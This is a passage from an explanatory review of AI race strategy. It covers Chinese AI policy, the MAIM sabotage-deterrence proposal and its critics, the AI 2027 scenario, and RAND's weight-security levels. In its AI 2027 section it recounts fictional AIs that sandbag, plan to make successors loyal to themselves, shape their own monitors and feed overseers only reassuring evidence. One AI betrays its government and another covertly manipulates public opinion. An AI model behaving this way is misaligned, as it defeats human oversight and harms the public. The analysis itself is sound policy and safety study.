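Their reasons for wanting such a system are largely commercial. Automated research could shorten development, reduce labour and computing costs, and give a company an advantage over its competitors. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin in China, as it could in the United States, without the government deciding to race to superintelligence. A rival worried about the result may care little whether it came from a secret state programme or a company trying to cut costs.

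In *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Jacques Thibodeau (jacquesthibs) has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence. He warns that this could change quickly. Mint similarly reports that some engineers at China's top laboratories consider an existential threat remote because the technology is still young and they are months or more behind the Americans.

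Leading Chinese researchers have also described their field as better at following others' work than at developing new methods. At a conference in January 2026, Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who had worked at OpenAI, said Chinese teams could usually reproduce a method within months once someone had proved it worked. He said they were less willing to take on problems that might have no solution, such as getting AI to keep learning after training. He also named chipmaking equipment as a main bottleneck. His remarks appear in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*.

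In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) described Chinese developers trying to close the gap in self-improving AI as Anthropic said its own systems were getting closer to it. If Yao is right, American progress helps Chinese companies by showing them which methods are worth copying. A faster American programme would then speed up China's progress too, and an American slowdown would leave Chinese companies with fewer proven methods to copy. They could still catch up with what American companies had already shown to be possible, but after that they might have to take the risks that Yao says they avoid.

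### The warning in Qiushi

On 16 November 2026, Qiushi warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" is less definite than the English one, and some readers take it to mean an "intelligence burst".

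The article followed several official warnings. In 2025 China's internet regulator wrote that AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence, acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. In July 2026 the country's leader, Xi Jinping, said that AI must always remain under human control. Chinese officials are therefore familiar with the idea of an intelligence explosion and the danger of misalignment.

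Officials who expect an intelligence explosion might want to prevent it, or they might race so that their own country controls it. Chinese officials may also fear for their own power, since Chen listed threats to Communist Party rule among the risks of AI. The Qiushi article doesn't call for slowing down, and it may express the journal's view rather than a change in policy. Two months earlier, a foreign ministry spokesman had dismissed American calls to slow AI development as "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War strategy to hold China back.

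The warning weakens the argument that Chinese leaders don't understand the risk and so would never consider an agreement. It is weaker evidence that they would accept one, especially one that preserved an American lead. When Xi called for human control in July, he also objected to countries putting their own security above that of others, which Mint reads as criticism of American restrictions on chip exports.

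### Who gains from the story of a race

American AI companies had reasons to welcome the commission's recommendation, which would have brought them government contracts and priority for scarce equipment. Helberg, who also suggested faster permits for data centres, was an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company with large military contracts. OpenAI was asking for more government funding for AI. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had argued the week before that the United States faced a "compute gap", although the commission found that the country led in total computing power.

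The situation reminded Lovely of the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians and defense officials claimed that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The claim helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and was used to justify a large military buildup. New intelligence later showed that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles while the United States had dozens.

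A company's financial stake in a claim is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger" to the world, and supported continued limits on chip exports. Anthropic was preparing to go public and would benefit if Chinese competitors had fewer chips. But Amodei also called for slower progress at the frontier, which a company interested only in faster growth would be unlikely to request.

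Chinese companies and officials can use the race story in the same way. A laboratory strengthens its case for state support by promising to match the latest American model, and a security ministry strengthens its case for supervising AI by describing it as a battleground. Hawks in each country can then cite the other side's statements as evidence.

### How much certainty racing requires

It is reasonable to fear that China will race to build AGI, even without proof that it has begun. Governments can change their aims faster than a rival can build data centres, and the Chinese government has shown that it can push its companies to match an American system quickly. Z.ai and others are already working on the technology that could start an intelligence explosion. If the American government waited for conclusive evidence, it might get that evidence too late to respond.

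How strong the evidence needs to be depends on what someone wants to justify with it. Take again the invented country from the first section, for which racing carries a 30% risk of losing control and a 5% risk of authoritarian domination. If it spends a year on safety instead, the risk of losing control is 15%, and the risk of domination is 25% if the rival is racing but only 5% if it isn't. Let *p* be the probability that the rival is racing. For someone who thinks the two outcomes equally bad, the risks of slowing down add up to

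15 + 5 + 20*p*.

This exceeds the 35 points of risk from racing only if *p* is above 75%. Someone who put the chance of a Chinese race at 50% would have good reason to worry but should still prefer to slow down. If they considered authoritarian domination twice as bad as losing control, the threshold would fall to 37.5%, and they should prefer to race.

Precautions with smaller downsides, such as protecting model weights from theft, make sense even if a Chinese race to AGI is fairly unlikely. A public Manhattan Project requires more certainty because it could provoke a Chinese one. The case for it would become stronger if China stopped publishing the weights of its best models, moved chips from many companies into a single programme, or gave up other uses of AI to speed up research on self-improvement. The restrictions that regulators were considering in July would be a step in that direction,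 although they could also be a precaution against foreign hackers using Chinese models.

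## Superintelligence Strategy (2025): deterrence by the threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that an American Manhattan Project for AI could provoke an attack as well as a race. They accept that superintelligence could give one country a decisive strategic advantage, but conclude that no country should try to build it alone because its rivals would sabotage the attempt. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.

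### Why rivals wouldn't wait

Superintelligence Strategy warns most about "intelligence recursion", its name for AI research that AI systems do entirely on their own. It says, as Aschenbrenner does, that this could fit a decade of progress into a year. The country controlling that research might then get far ahead of all its rivals.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes loss of control as "highly likely and the default" if people start a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, at full speed, even with the best existing safeguards. Those safeguards are only moderately reliable, and nobody can rehearse the later stages of a recursion without risking disaster. The paper raises the concern that governments would accept a risk of 10% or more to avoid losing to a rival. By comparison, when Manhattan Project scientists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur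 Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million.

A rival therefore has reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails. If the leading state keeps control of its superintelligence, the rival may be at its mercy, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to disable such a project before it produces superintelligence, and expect this threat to discourage governments from starting one. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

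Superintelligence Strategy describes the possible attacks as a ladder. Spying comes first, followed by covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. A state that starts near the bottom gives its rival a chance to stop before the conflict grows. For this to work, each government must know what the other would do, and both must be able to tell a data centre running a recursion from one running ordinary services.

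Both sides' projects must also stay vulnerable to sabotage. Superintelligence Strategy therefore recommends that governments agree not to fortify their data centres. Its precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that neither could hope to survive a nuclear war it had started.

Superintelligence Strategy presents the standoff as temporary. Economic growth and better relations might eventually allow countries to run a slow recursion under joint supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreement to share the benefits. MAIM is meant to postpone superintelligence until then.

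### The objection to a Manhattan Project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject unrestricted development because it would help terrorists as well as rival states. They also reject a voluntary moratorium triggered by dangerous AI abilities, because armed forces want many of those abilities and each side would suspect the other of continuing development in secret.

The third proposal that Superintelligence Strategy criticizes is the AI Manhattan Project that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended. The paper describes a desert compound full of leading researchers, many of them necessarily Chinese nationals, which satellites could easily find and missiles could destroy. Its more serious objection is that the plan assumes China would wait quietly while the United States either gained power over China or lost control of the technology.

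Parts of this criticism fit Aschenbrenner's government project better than the commission's proposal, which called for contracts and priority supplies but no secret compound. The central objection applies to both, and also to a private company about to give its country the same advantage. Aschenbrenner wanted to offer China a deal only after building a lead, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the two countries to restrain each other before either is clearly winning.

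Corin Katzke, who contributed to the draft of *Superintelligence Strategy*, and Gideon Futerman reached a similar conclusion about racing in a separate game-theoretic study. The Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* reports that they considered a race to superintelligence even more dangerous for international stability than the nuclear arms race. They thought it would increase the risks of war and loss of control, and would undermine liberal democracy.

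### Terrorists and ordinary competition

Threats of sabotage are unlikely to stop terrorist groups, so the second part of the strategy, nonproliferation, aims to keep them from getting dangerous AI. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, using licences, inspections and features that disable smuggled chips. Developers would protect model weights and verify the identity of customers who want access to dangerous biological knowledge. Countries would agree not to publish the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist.

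*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends security good enough to stop terrorists and rogue employees, but not the best Chinese spies. If American companies excluded every possible spy, they would lose many of their best researchers, and China might take such secrecy as a sign that the United States was preparing a bid for dominance. Aschenbrenner wanted much tighter security, but in a MAIM standoff some theft might be useful because it keeps the two sides closer in AI capability.

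The third part, competitiveness, allows countries to compete over chips, drones and the use of AI in their economies and armed forces. Superintelligence Strategy says the most urgent task for the United States and its allies is to make advanced chips outside Taiwan, because a Chinese invasion could cut off the supply. It also recommends easier immigration for AI scientists and legal duties for AI agents, such as loyalty to the people they work for.

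### When the threat works

A simple game shows what the threat of sabotage has to achieve. A leading state can hold back or make a bid for superintelligence, and its rival can wait or try to stop the bid. As an illustration, suppose a state's payoff is 100 if it dominates its rival and −100 if it is dominated or control of AI is lost. If the rival waits, a bid has an 80% chance of domination and a 20% chance of loss of control. The leader's expected payoff is then 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60, while the rival gets −100 in both outcomes.

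| Outcome | Leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| The leader holds back | 0 | 0 |
| The leader bids and the rival waits | 60 | −100 |
| The leader bids and the rival stops it | −20 | −10 |

When the rival stops a bid, the leader has wasted 20 on the project, and the rival loses 10 because the leader may retaliate. The rival would rather lose 10 than 100, so its threat is believable. A leader who is certain the rival would succeed prefers 0 to −20, so it holds back. This is an equilibrium, meaning neither side could do better by changing only its own plan.

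Usually the leader won't be certain. If *q* is the probability that the rival stops the bid in time, then a bid is worth

60 × (1 − *q*) − 20 × *q* = 60 − 80*q*.

Deterrence holds only if *q* is above 75%. If the leader hides enough of its progress to reduce *q* to 60%, a bid is worth 12 and deterrence fails. A breakthrough too fast for the rival to answer might reduce *q* to 20%, which would make a bid worth 44.

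Unclear red lines cause a different problem. Suppose the rival can't tell a bid from ordinary research, so a leader who holds back still faces a 50% chance of sabotage. Holding back is now worth −10 instead of 0, and *q* must exceed 87.5% for a bid to be the worse choice. The rival also has to decide how much suspicion justifies an attack. If sabotage would work but leave the rival with a loss of 10, and ignoring a real bid would mean a loss of 100, it should attack once it thinks a bid is more than 10% likely. That would produce many false alarms. If it expected retaliation to raise the loss from attacking to 60, it would wait until it was more than 60% sure, and by then it might be too late.

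Fear of misalignment makes deterrence easier. If the leader thought an unhindered bid had a 40% chance of ending in loss of control, the bid would be worth only 20, and any *q* above 50% would deter it. If the leader put that risk above 50%, it would hold back without any threat.

According to one objection, mutual restraint can't be an equilibrium, because superintelligence might bring unlimited benefits. If the prize is infinite, even a tiny chance of winning outweighs any finite loss, and only sabotage that was certain to succeed could deter a bid. But the same reasoning would make an infinite loss, such as human extinction, outweigh any finite gain, and a bid that risked both would have no meaningful average value. A very large finite prize is a more serious problem for deterrence. If an unhindered bid were worth 1,980, *q* would have to exceed 99% to deter it.

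Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to several critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Adam Khoja, Hendrycks' colleague at the Center for AI Safety, had helped with the original paper. Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe a state would pursue dominance whatever the consequences if it expected a strong response. In the game, a stronger response means a larger loss for a leader whose bid fails. If that loss were 200 instead of 20, a *q* of about 23% would deter a bid worth 60. But a loss of 200 would probably require attacks on more than the AI project, which would increase the danger of war.

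### Would sabotage stop a determined state?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that the threat would deter anyone. They argued that a state that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. If the two losses were exactly equal, the −20 in the game would become 0, and the leader would have nothing to lose by trying.

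David Abecassis made a related argument in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, though he wrote for himself. He distinguished deterrence by denial, which convinces an opponent that an action will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation that would outweigh the gains even if the action succeeds. MAIM is mainly denial, and he thought sabotage would only delay a project. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the simulation exercises Abecassis had seen, which he admitted were a small sample, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects but never halted them.

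Abecassis concluded that MAIM would have to threaten much more than the AI project, and so would become riskier. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that MAIM would be useful even if it failed to prevent superintelligence. They argued that limited sabotage would show how seriously a rival objected. A state that wanted to continue its project would have to spend money protecting its data centres. If it refused inspections or negotiations, others would have clearer evidence of its intentions.

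This reply makes a good case that sabotage could slow a bid, but a weaker one that the threat of sabotage would prevent it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise concludes that deterrence might delay progress but is unlikely to stop it permanently. Delay would be valuable if people used the time to make AI safer. But enforcing the delay could become more dangerous, because once projects could withstand cyberattacks and other sabotage, missile strikes might be the only threat left.

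A rival might also not dare to carry out the threat. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might rather accept the possibility of American domination than risk nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja cite American nuclear threats to show that deterrence can work even when a country doesn't say exactly which cyberattacks would bring retaliation. Both points can be true, but if the nuclear threat has protected American power stations, it might also protect American data centres, which would make China's threat to sabotage them less believable.

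### Could a rival tell when to act?

A nuclear attack is easy to recognise, but automated research grows gradually. Wildeford and Delaney warn that a state could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. For example, OpenAI's research agents improved during 2026, but no single day was an obvious time for a rival to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully autonomous AI research is a usable red line. They think a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human help would clearly justify disruption. They argue that the line doesn't have to be exact, because governments can clarify it through talks and, if necessary, early acts of sabotage. This is a reasonable answer to the demand for precision, but it leaves open what a government should do about a laboratory where AI does most of the research and people still choose the projects.

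Abecassis thinks this line comes too late. He notes that some people expect a recursion to move too fast for anyone to notice and respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give it months or years to produce superintelligence. Their strategy requires the process to take longer than days, so that a rival can respond in time, but less than decades, when the rival may be able to catch up and has less reason to risk an attack.

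Even with several months to act, a rival has to know what is happening. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes how a rival could miss a dangerous advance or sabotage a harmless project. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information increases the danger, but argue that it would do so in any race to superintelligence. They want to reduce the danger through communication and verification. Abecassis argues that this plan is circular, because a government would threaten sabotage to obtain inspections but might need inspections to know when the threat was justified. Governments could start by spying. Hendrycks and Khoja think security at most laboratories is lax enough for this, but their plan would be harder to carry out if security improved.

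Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power needed for frontier AI. Chip factories and large data centres are easier to monitor, but a limit on them would also delay useful AI.

### Would MAIM make war more likely?

Rehman and colleagues feared that each government would study the other's AI work so anxiously that a misunderstanding could start a war. They called the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" and considered threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answered that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence. They added that Russia, for example, wouldn't rely on an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully.

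"Superintelligence Strategy" is right that some of the danger would exist without MAIM. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology, and a frightened government could attack an AI project whether or not anyone had named the strategy. But the paper also recommends preparing more cyberattacks and leaving data centres vulnerable. Those choices could make war more or less likely, so the danger of racing alone doesn't justify them.

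The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also inconclusive. Under MAD, neither side gains by striking first because the other can retaliate, but MAIM depends on a state acting before its rival succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them.

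### Later estimates and alternatives

Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* later divided the prediction into three steps. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If that also happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down to avoid a world war. The probability of all three is therefore about 25%.

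These are personal judgments, and the first is especially uncertain because there is limited evidence that Chinese leaders expect superintelligence. Delaney also distinguishes between predicting that MAIM will happen and claiming that it should. Someone might think sabotage is likely but want to prevent it because they consider nuclear war worse than an American victory. Someone else might welcome sabotage because they think developers have little chance of solving alignment without the delay it would cause.

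Two later papers that share authors with the RAND commentary offer alternatives that rely less on threats. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr suggests that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely, keep investing so as not to fall far behind, and prepare its society for disasters caused by AI. He also suggests spreading out and protecting data centres so that a first strike could not succeed. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also aim to make the AI industry more resilient, partly so that American progress can continue without disruption.

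Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small advances, at different times in different fields, and his proposal depends on this. Each country would then have time to respond before the other gained an overwhelming lead. If an intelligence explosion began anyway, a rival would have fewer ways to slow it because the data centres would be protected, and a promise not to attack would then be hardest to keep.

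## AI 2027: one forecast with a race ending and a slowdown ending

An intelligence explosion might leave officials only weeks to decide whether to let it continue. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) imagines such a decision. The scenario tells a single story up to October 2027, then splits into two endings that start from the same technology, Chinese rival and signs of danger. In one, an American committee votes to continue, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the committee votes to slow down, and AI stays under human control, but only a few people hold that control.

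The AI Futures Project based the story on trends in AI, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, according to the web version of *AI 2027*. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the text to make it more engaging. When it came out, the authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median forecasts, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later. They thought progress during 2027 could be up to five times faster or slower than in the story.

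### The story up to October 2027

The leading American company is the fictional OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. OpenBrain focuses on AI that can help with AI research, and its algorithms soon improve much faster than they would without AI.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's newest system | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 automates routine coding | 1.5 times |
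| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches top research engineers | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 codes better than any human | 4 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 does AI research better than any human | 50 times |

In the scenario, the Chinese government starts merging the country's AI research around DeepCent in mid-2026, when the company is about six months behind OpenBrain. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2. The US retaliates with cyberattacks, but they do little damage because DeepCent has cut its main data centre off from outside networks. By August DeepCent is only two months behind, even though China has 10% of the world's computing power for AI and OpenBrain alone has 20%. China would like an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats fail.

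Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and the trainers could check its honesty only in a few narrow fields, so it cares about succeeding and advancing AI and treats OpenBrain's written rules as a nuisance. Agent-4 plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to it.

OpenBrain's researchers find signs of this. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if they had been underperforming on purpose. Tools for reading its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover when its work doesn't require it. Each sign could have an innocent explanation.

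### The vote

In October a whistleblower gives the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. In response, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up the American lead. To slow down without losing the lead, the government would have to sabotage DeepCent, probably with physical attacks, or negotiate a treaty at the last minute. Both seem extreme, so the chief executive suggests extra safety training and monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

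In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain gets proof that Agent-4 is misaligned only after it slows down, because the tests take time and require restrictions on Agent-4. A committee that insisted on proof before slowing down would therefore never get it, even though asking for proof first seems reasonable when a rival is two months behind.

Fear of China also makes the committee overlook what would happen if DeepCent took the lead. The committee worries about a superintelligence that obeys Beijing, but nobody in the story builds one. DeepCent's AI is misaligned in both endings, so the Chinese government would also have lost control if DeepCent had won the race.

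### The race ending

The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain changes a few rules and retrains it slightly, which removes the warning signs but does not fix the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4.

OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November 2027. Older models are supposed to monitor it, but two of them are too weak, Agent-4 is on its side, and Agent-5 designed much of the monitoring system. Agent-5 makes sure the committee sees only reassuring evidence. DeepCent falls three months behind, and China offers major concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees with them.

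In the race ending, Agent-5 advises many of the most powerful people in Washington by the end of 2027. During 2028 it persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same case about the United States in Beijing. Both countries give their AI systems factories, robots and weapons. In 2029 the two systems propose a peace treaty that would replace them both with a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1. Its official purpose is to help everyone flourish, but it serves the two misaligned systems. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its expanding factories.

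In the race ending, the United States increases its lead but still loses everything. OpenBrain lets a system it has reason to distrust design both its own successor and the safeguards meant to catch that successor. After that, each month without a disaster makes people trust the AI more.

Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the plot would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as an ordinary corporate lobbyist. Important people already want to believe Agent-5 is safe, and it gives them reasons to.

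### The slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so they have to communicate in English, and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. The researchers isolate older copies and ask each one about its research. The copies can't coordinate their lies, so they contradict one another. The researchers discover that Agent-4 has been hiding a method for understanding the inner workings of AI systems, which it wanted to use to make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

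Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. It speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and it is also misaligned. But researchers can now see any plotting and learn how its training went wrong. They use these lessons to build Safer-2, which is aligned and still reasons in readable English. By January 2028, Safer-2 is about as capable as Agent-4 was the previous October.

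These three months use up the entire American lead. OpenBrain can take this time because the president uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government emergency powers over industry, to shut down the AGI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises from 20% to 50%, about five times DeepCent's share. American cyberattacks also slow DeepCent down, by 25% at first and later by 40%.

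China again wants both countries to slow down and considers war if the United States refuses. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international inspectorate, but neither government trusts the other and none of these happens. In February 2028 the president chooses a strategy called "We win, they lose". Superintelligence arrives in April with Safer-4. Some of the alignment team beg for more time and don't get it, because DeepCent is close behind.

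The two countries make a deal in July, and their AI systems arrange most of it. DeepCent-2 secretly tells Safer-4 that it doesn't care about China. It offers to let the Americans do as they like on Earth, even overthrow the Chinese government, in exchange for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 tells the White House, but DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the public peace treaty. As in the race ending, the treaty creates an AI called Consensus-1, and both countries replace their chips with new ones that can run only AI that obeys it. Unlike in the race ending, one of the AI systems that arranged the treaty is aligned with its human owners.

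The slowdown ending still involves racing. OpenBrain gives up its lead for about three months, regains it with other companies' computing power, and wins. Success requires a large reserve of computing power and a way to read an AI's thoughts that still works when the AI is better than people at research. It also requires China not to attack during the months when it is most afraid, and the Chinese AI to betray its own government. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* calls the race ending the only realistic path and objects that the slowdown contains "wildly optimistic miracles".

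### Who controls the winning system

The slowdown also concentrates power. The enlarged Oversight Committee has five to ten technology executives and about as many government officials, including the president. Together they command the AI systems that run the robot army and advise the government. Some members fantasise about taking over the world, but they hold back, partly because they fear betrayal and partly because the tools that detect a misaligned AI would also reveal an AI secretly loyal to one person. All members can read one another's conversations with the AI.

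The committee keeps the 2028 presidential election mostly fair because enough of its members vote to. It also instructs the public version of Safer-4 to improve people's opinion of AI without telling them. In 2030 the AI systems help bring down the Chinese government in a bloodless coup, and a world government under obvious American control follows.

Kokotajlo and colleagues don't say whether the committee ever gives up its power. They find it plausible that members who want to share power would involve Congress, but also that the committee would subvert democracy and rule indefinitely. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours is more pessimistic, describing the alternative to extinction as an irreversible concentration of power.

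### What the group recommends

Kokotajlo and colleagues think the committee is right to slow down, but they don't endorse many of the other choices in either ending. They wrote the race ending first because they found it most plausible. For the slowdown ending, they looked for the most likely way people could stay in control from the same starting point. They consider that ending too optimistic about alignment and don't think anyone should aim for it, although they suspect OpenAI and Anthropic are aiming for something similar. In 2025 they promised their own policy proposals and meanwhile pointed readers to a *Time* article about making AI companies more transparent.

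In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published its main proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes what the group thinks should happen and is not a forecast. In this scenario the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They verify each other's slowdown while companies in several countries continue to develop AI slowly (Axios, *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, 2026). Kokotajlo wants those companies to publish "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their safety work. In August the group added tentative proposals for regulation within the United States.

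Plan A reverses much of the slowdown ending, in which one company absorbs its competitors, works in secret and defeats China. Plan A depends on a deal that both governments in *AI 2027* consider and reject. Kokotajlo and colleagues had already argued that the obstacles to such a deal were more political than technical. Each country could install monitoring devices on the other's chips. Both would probably hide some data centres, but a hidden data centre with 5% of the original computing power could do research at only about 5% of the speed. This estimate is less reassuring if hidden researchers find much better algorithms, or if the agreement has to last until 2040.

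Critics who want faster progress dismissed the fear behind Plan A, according to Semafor. Kokotajlo replied that his group is "not exactly de-growthers" and that people have to avoid the risks to get the benefits. Even under Plan A, only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s.

### Reception in Washington

*AI 2027* quickly reached the White House. Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist, interviewed Kokotajlo in May 2025 for *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Six days later he released *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, an interview with the vice president. Vance had read the scenario. He didn't rule out a pause if AI seemed to be escaping human control, but he worried that China would keep going and gain the advantage.

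The vice president's worry is the same one that persuades the committee in the race ending. His willingness to discuss a pause was still notable, since American officials usually approached new technology as a competition with China. But the scenario evidently hadn't convinced him that slowing down was safer. A year later, Kokotajlo had modest expectations of politicians, but he told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

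### What the two endings can show

The happier outcome of the slowdown ending isn't evidence that slowing down works, even though the two endings look like an experiment in which only the vote changes. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the slowdown ending to find a way for people to stay in control. They also decided in advance that Agent-4 was misaligned. If it had been aligned, the committee would have kept its lead and its control by pressing on, and slowing down would have been an unnecessary risk.

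The invented country from the first section has a 30% risk of losing control if it races. The race ending describes one way this could happen but gives no reason to think the risk is 30% rather than 3%.

Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to examine but less likely to come true. Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, acknowledges this trade-off in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) and defends specific hypotheses as useful even when each is unlikely. For example, if the slowdown ending needed five things to go right after the vote, and each had a 70% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be about 17%. Slowing down might also succeed in some other way, so 17% would not be its overall chance of success. Loss of control could likewise happen in many ways that look nothing like the race ending.

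Faster, Please!'s *Superintelligence soon* proposes a harsher test for *AI 2040*, in which one plainly absurd premise is enough to dismiss a whole scenario. That is reasonable only if the conclusion depends on the premise. Readers can reject the biological weapons in the race ending and still worry about a company that lets a suspect AI build its successor. But most of the warning depends on the premise that training could produce an AI like Agent-4.

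An accurate prediction adds credibility only to the premises it tests. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander credits *AI 2027* with foreseeing the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026. The scenario also had China start merging its AI companies' research in mid-2026, but the real companies still compete. The correct prediction about coding agents therefore supports the forecast of automated research more than it supports the picture of a unified Chinese rival, which persuades the committee in the race ending.

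The scenario is more useful for finding out what a plan assumes. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) puts two American competitors only one month behind OpenBrain, and no longer assumes that OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 after learning that it is misaligned. With a lead that short, a company that paused alone for three months would fall behind its American competitors before China caught up.

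## Securing the AI laboratories against theft

People who disagree about racing to superintelligence mostly agree that spies shouldn't be able to copy it. For those who want the United States to win, a stolen model erases the lead. Advocates of pacing want to use a lead for safety work, but they gain little if a rival copies the leading system. A halt would depend on inspectors noticing the huge training run that a forbidden system requires, but a government that had stolen the weights could skip the training. Misalignment is another reason for tight security, because barriers that stop spies from copying a model out of a data centre may also stop the model from copying itself out.

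Slowing down gives spies more time to steal the leading laboratory's best model. Suppose they have a 5% chance of copying it each month. Over a year of safety work, the chance that they succeed at least once is about 46%. If better security cuts the monthly chance to 1%, the chance over the year falls to about 11%.

The main exception to this agreement is *Superintelligence Strategy*, whose plan for deterrence leaves room for some Chinese spying.

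### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) contains the best-known scale for this kind of security. It draws on interviews with about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and lists 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribing employees and raiding a building. It defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers that a laboratory could probably keep out.

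| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Restricted access to sensitive files, two-step logins |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but hinders copying, two independent layers of defence |
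| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how much data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network except when serving users, eight independent layers |

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed about the top two. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a major power's top-priority operation. In 2024, RAND's researchers judged that SL5 was not yet possible and expected laboratories to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

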